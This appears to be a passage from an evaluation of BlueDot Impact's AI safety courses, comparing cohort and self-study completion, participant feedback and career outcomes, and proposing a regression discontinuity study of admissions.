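BlueDot counted a project as high-quality only if it was novel, clearly communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to other people. The share of participants who met this standard almost doubled between March and June, after BlueDot changed the project phase to keep people in the same group instead of reshuffling them, give them templates for the proposal and write-up, and have them set explicit goals. But BlueDot also formally hired project judges for the first time in June, so different judging may account for part of the improvement.

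These courses took about three months. AGI Strategy is much shorter and has no project phase, so its completion rate could be quite different. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no newer attendance or completion report among its early 2026 posts, and the blog's archive up to November has none either.

Leaf, which runs selective online courses for teenagers, reported that 87% of 368 participants earned certificates in its winter 2026 round. The course was about as long as AGI Strategy, lasting five weeks and taking at least 25 hours. BlueDot found in March 2024 that high-school students were its least reliable participants, attending an average of only 4.5 sessions, so the length and design of a course may matter more than the participants' age. However, Leaf chose its participants from 3,901 applicants, so the 87% is a poor guide to what an open course could achieve.

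### Completion without a group

The nearest substitute for a self-study figure is the completion rate of open online courses, which is usually low. Jones cited typical rates of 2–15% for eight-week courses and 1–8% for 12-week courses. The Geneva Learning Foundation's *Are courses obsolete?* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of students finished the early courses of Udacity, an online education company. It also cites 2019 research in *Science*, in which 52% of people who registered for open online courses never opened the course materials.

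The gap between 67% and 5% combines the effect of the group with a large selection effect. Registering for an open course takes a minute, and many people do it only to look around, whereas BlueDot participants have written an application, been chosen and agreed to meet a group at a fixed time. A fairer test would randomly assign applicants either to join a cohort or to do the same readings alone.

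For now, the figures can only show how large the reach of self-study would have to be. Suppose a share *c* of cohort participants finish and a share *s* of self-studiers do. A course with *N* participants produces *cN* finishers, while *M* self-studiers produce *sM*. The two numbers are equal when

*M* = (*c*/*s*) × *N*.

If 67% of cohort participants and an illustrative 5% of self-studiers finish, it takes about 13 self-studiers to produce as many completions as one cohort participant. At a self-study rate of 2%, it takes about 34, and at 15%, between four and five. The ratio depends just as much on who counts as a starter. If 5% of people who register finish but 52% never open the materials, about 10% of those who start finish, and the ratio falls to roughly six.

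Attracting 13 self-study readers may still cost less than teaching one cohort participant. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course cost about £440 per student, while its LinkedIn advertisements for the June 2024 course cost £1.67 per click. If every click produced someone who started the curriculum, 13 starters would cost about £22. They would cost as much as one cohort place only if about one click in 20 led to a start. The comparison is rough because the two costs come from different years and the advertisements were for a cohort, but it suggests that low completion alone isn't a good argument against open courses.

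A stronger argument for cohorts is that their finishers may have gained more. They have defended their views to other people, had a facilitator correct their mistakes and met potential collaborators. Someone who finishes alone may have completed every reading without testing whether they understood it. But people who finish without anyone expecting them to are unusually persistent, and may be more likely to act on what they learned. Attending session 8 also doesn't prove that a participant did the reading. The calculation counts finishers on both routes equally for convenience, though they may not have gained equally.

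### What participants reported and what BlueDot assessed

BlueDot sent its March 2024 survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out early. When Jones asked what had been most valuable, 63% of responses mentioned the readings and exercises, which people can also use without joining a cohort. Half mentioned the group discussions, 24% contact with other participants, 20% the facilitators and 15% completing a project. Jones doesn't give a response rate, so people who enjoyed the course may be overrepresented.

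In June, participants again credited the discussions with helping them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. In the project phase, they valued the accountability more than the feedback, partly because other group members often worked on different topics and couldn't offer expert advice. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer similarly wrote that the discussions helped them remember the reading and the regular schedule kept them going through a busy few weeks.

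Feedback from the 2021 round suggests that regular meetings held participants accountable only for the work they expected to discuss. Many skipped the exercises or saw little use in them, because facilitators never asked about them. BlueDot's later courses built session activities around exercises, and participants in March 2024 consistently named teach-swap-explain, the activity that most depends on preparation, among their favourites.

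BlueDot has less evidence of what participants could do by the end of a course. Jones judged the June 2024 course against three aims, using project submissions, comprehension exercises, interviews and facilitators' impressions.

| Aim | Main evidence | Jones's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Interviews, exercises, discussions and projects | Participants picked it up very well |
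| Motivation | Interviews, facilitators' impressions and projects | "Okay, but not excellent" |
| Skills | Projects, interviews and facilitators' feedback | "Okay, but not excellent" |

Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main techniques. But participants marked their own comprehension exercises, and BlueDot didn't report a pre-course test, so it's unclear how much they already knew. Participants also often didn't grasp the scale of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on, which is a significant weakness in a course meant to direct people towards those problems.

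The skills were critical thinking, written communication and research taste, which is the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Jones thought most participants' research taste had gone from poor to okay, and that their writing was only slightly better than in the previous round. The discussions helped with critical thinking, but not very directly.

Knowledge was the strongest result and is also the easiest part to get from the open curriculum, though people may not learn it as well alone. The Geneva Learning Foundation cites a 2020 meta-analysis of tutoring that found an average gain of about 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student ahead of about 64% of people without a tutor. The gain from a cohort could be smaller, because a facilitator shares two hours among eight people. BlueDot could measure it by giving self-study learners and cohort participants the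 same test and having judges mark their projects without knowing who had been in a cohort.

### Careers after the 2022 course

BlueDot's most detailed career study follows the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot offered places to 342 people and estimated from application forms that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of such work, and sent out a survey. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36% of the 342, although BlueDot reported 37%.

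BlueDot doesn't credit the course with all 105 additional people. In their applications, 85 of them had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot says the course helped these people find good roles sooner and do better work in them, but it doesn't say how much sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans.

The strongest claim rests on these 20 people. At £440 for each of 342 students, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. BlueDot first says that "most of the 20" would otherwise have done something else, but its conclusion counts all of them. If "most" meant 11, the cost would be nearly £13,700 each. Either amount could be good value if the person goes on to do important work for years, but the study doesn't measure the quality of that work.

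When BlueDot posted the study on a forum, commenters objected to its original title, which described people as "having an impact". One thought this was misguided because someone can work on AI safety without achieving much, or have an impact in another field. BlueDot changed the title to refer to people working on AI safety. The same commenter liked the course but found the promotional tone hard to trust.

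The comparison over time has other weaknesses. BlueDot used applications to count who was working in AI safety at the start but searched much more widely at the end, so its first count may have missed some people. Jobs in the field also became more common between the two counts, as BlueDot acknowledged. And because it had no attendance records for 2022, it couldn't check whether people who came every week did better than those who accepted a place but stopped coming.

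BlueDot could have learned more by also looking up the 108 applicants who didn't receive an offer. If many of them had found work in AI safety too, the course would deserve less credit. The comparison would still be imperfect, because BlueDot chose who received offers and the two groups would therefore have differed from the start.

### Comparing people on either side of the admission bar

In 2026, an independent evaluation specialist reviewed 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work, including BlueDot and MATS, a research fellowship that pairs participants with mentors. None had published data on a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a round began.

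BlueDot Impact claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The reviewer criticised it for not defining such a role, describing its method or stating how many graduates it had counted. In November 2026, the claim was still on BlueDot's homepage without that information. A reader can't tell whether a new job in the same organisation would count, or whether the total includes graduates who didn't answer a survey.

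A placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have entered it anyway and the employer had no equally good candidate for the job. Most programmes address the first condition by asking participants what they think would have happened without the programme. The reviewer found no programme that had published evidence on the second, which would require asking employers.

Some people replied that counting placements misses other benefits. A MATS staff member said that the fellowship mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety work faster, even if they would have got there eventually. The reviewer agreed that this was useful and suggested comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first role. Others pointed out that selective programmes save employers time by identifying good candidates. This would make a certificate valuable even if the course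 taught nothing, and self-study doesn't provide this benefit.

The hardest reply to answer came from someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps. They expected the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, so a study of borderline applicants would miss the people with the most impact. The reviewer replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, in which case a cohort's value would depend on whether it changes what those few people do.

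The reviewer proposed a method called regression discontinuity, which would work as follows for a course like BlueDot's:

1. Choose an outcome in advance, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Collect the admission scores and outcomes of accepted and rejected applicants, including from public profiles.
3. Estimate how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the admission bar.
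4. Measure any sudden jump at the bar.

Applicants who narrowly get in should be very similar to those who narrowly miss out. If 40% of those narrowly admitted and 30% of those narrowly rejected were working in AI safety, the course would have raised the chance by about ten percentage points for people near the bar. It is more plausible that the two groups are alike if admission scores predict performance poorly, as BlueDot's seemed to in 2024.

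BlueDot trains thousands of people, so it is better placed than most of the other programmes to run a regression discontinuity study. Even a simple comparison needs about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between rates of 30% and 40%, and regression discontinuity usually needs more. A fellowship with 15 places would have to pool its data with other programmes.

BlueDot's admissions process makes it harder to measure the effect of a place in a cohort. In 2024, staff reviewed applications again after rating them, so there may be no precise cutoff. A lottery among borderline applicants would solve this when there are too few facilitators for everyone. Rejected applicants can also get in later, which would make the effect of a place look smaller unless the study accounted for it.

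Many rejected applicants probably study the open curriculum, so the comparison would measure what a cohort place adds to the alternatives people have, including self-study. With permission to use course hub records, BlueDot could also see how many rejected applicants did the readings. But it couldn't just compare those who did with cohort members, because people who keep studying after a rejection are likely to be more determined.

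### Prior courses and fellowship applications

Data from MATS offers a limited check on whether taking more courses helps people get into competitive programmes. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether applicants who had done more kinds of AI safety activity, including structured courses and research programmes, were more likely to end up on a mentor's ranked list. It covered about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 round, who listed their own activities.

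In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant would have the higher count about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. A score for how closely applicants' views on AI risks matched a reference answer separated the two groups better, at 64.6%.

This doesn't show that BlueDot's courses are useless for getting into MATS. The count gives an introductory course the same weight as a research programme, and a fault in the application form made the data on which courses people had taken unreliable. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined how well people performed during the fellowship, but didn't include prior courses as a possible predictor. For future rounds, MATS suggests replacing the list of activities with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed,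 which someone who has studied alone can answer as well as a BlueDot graduate.
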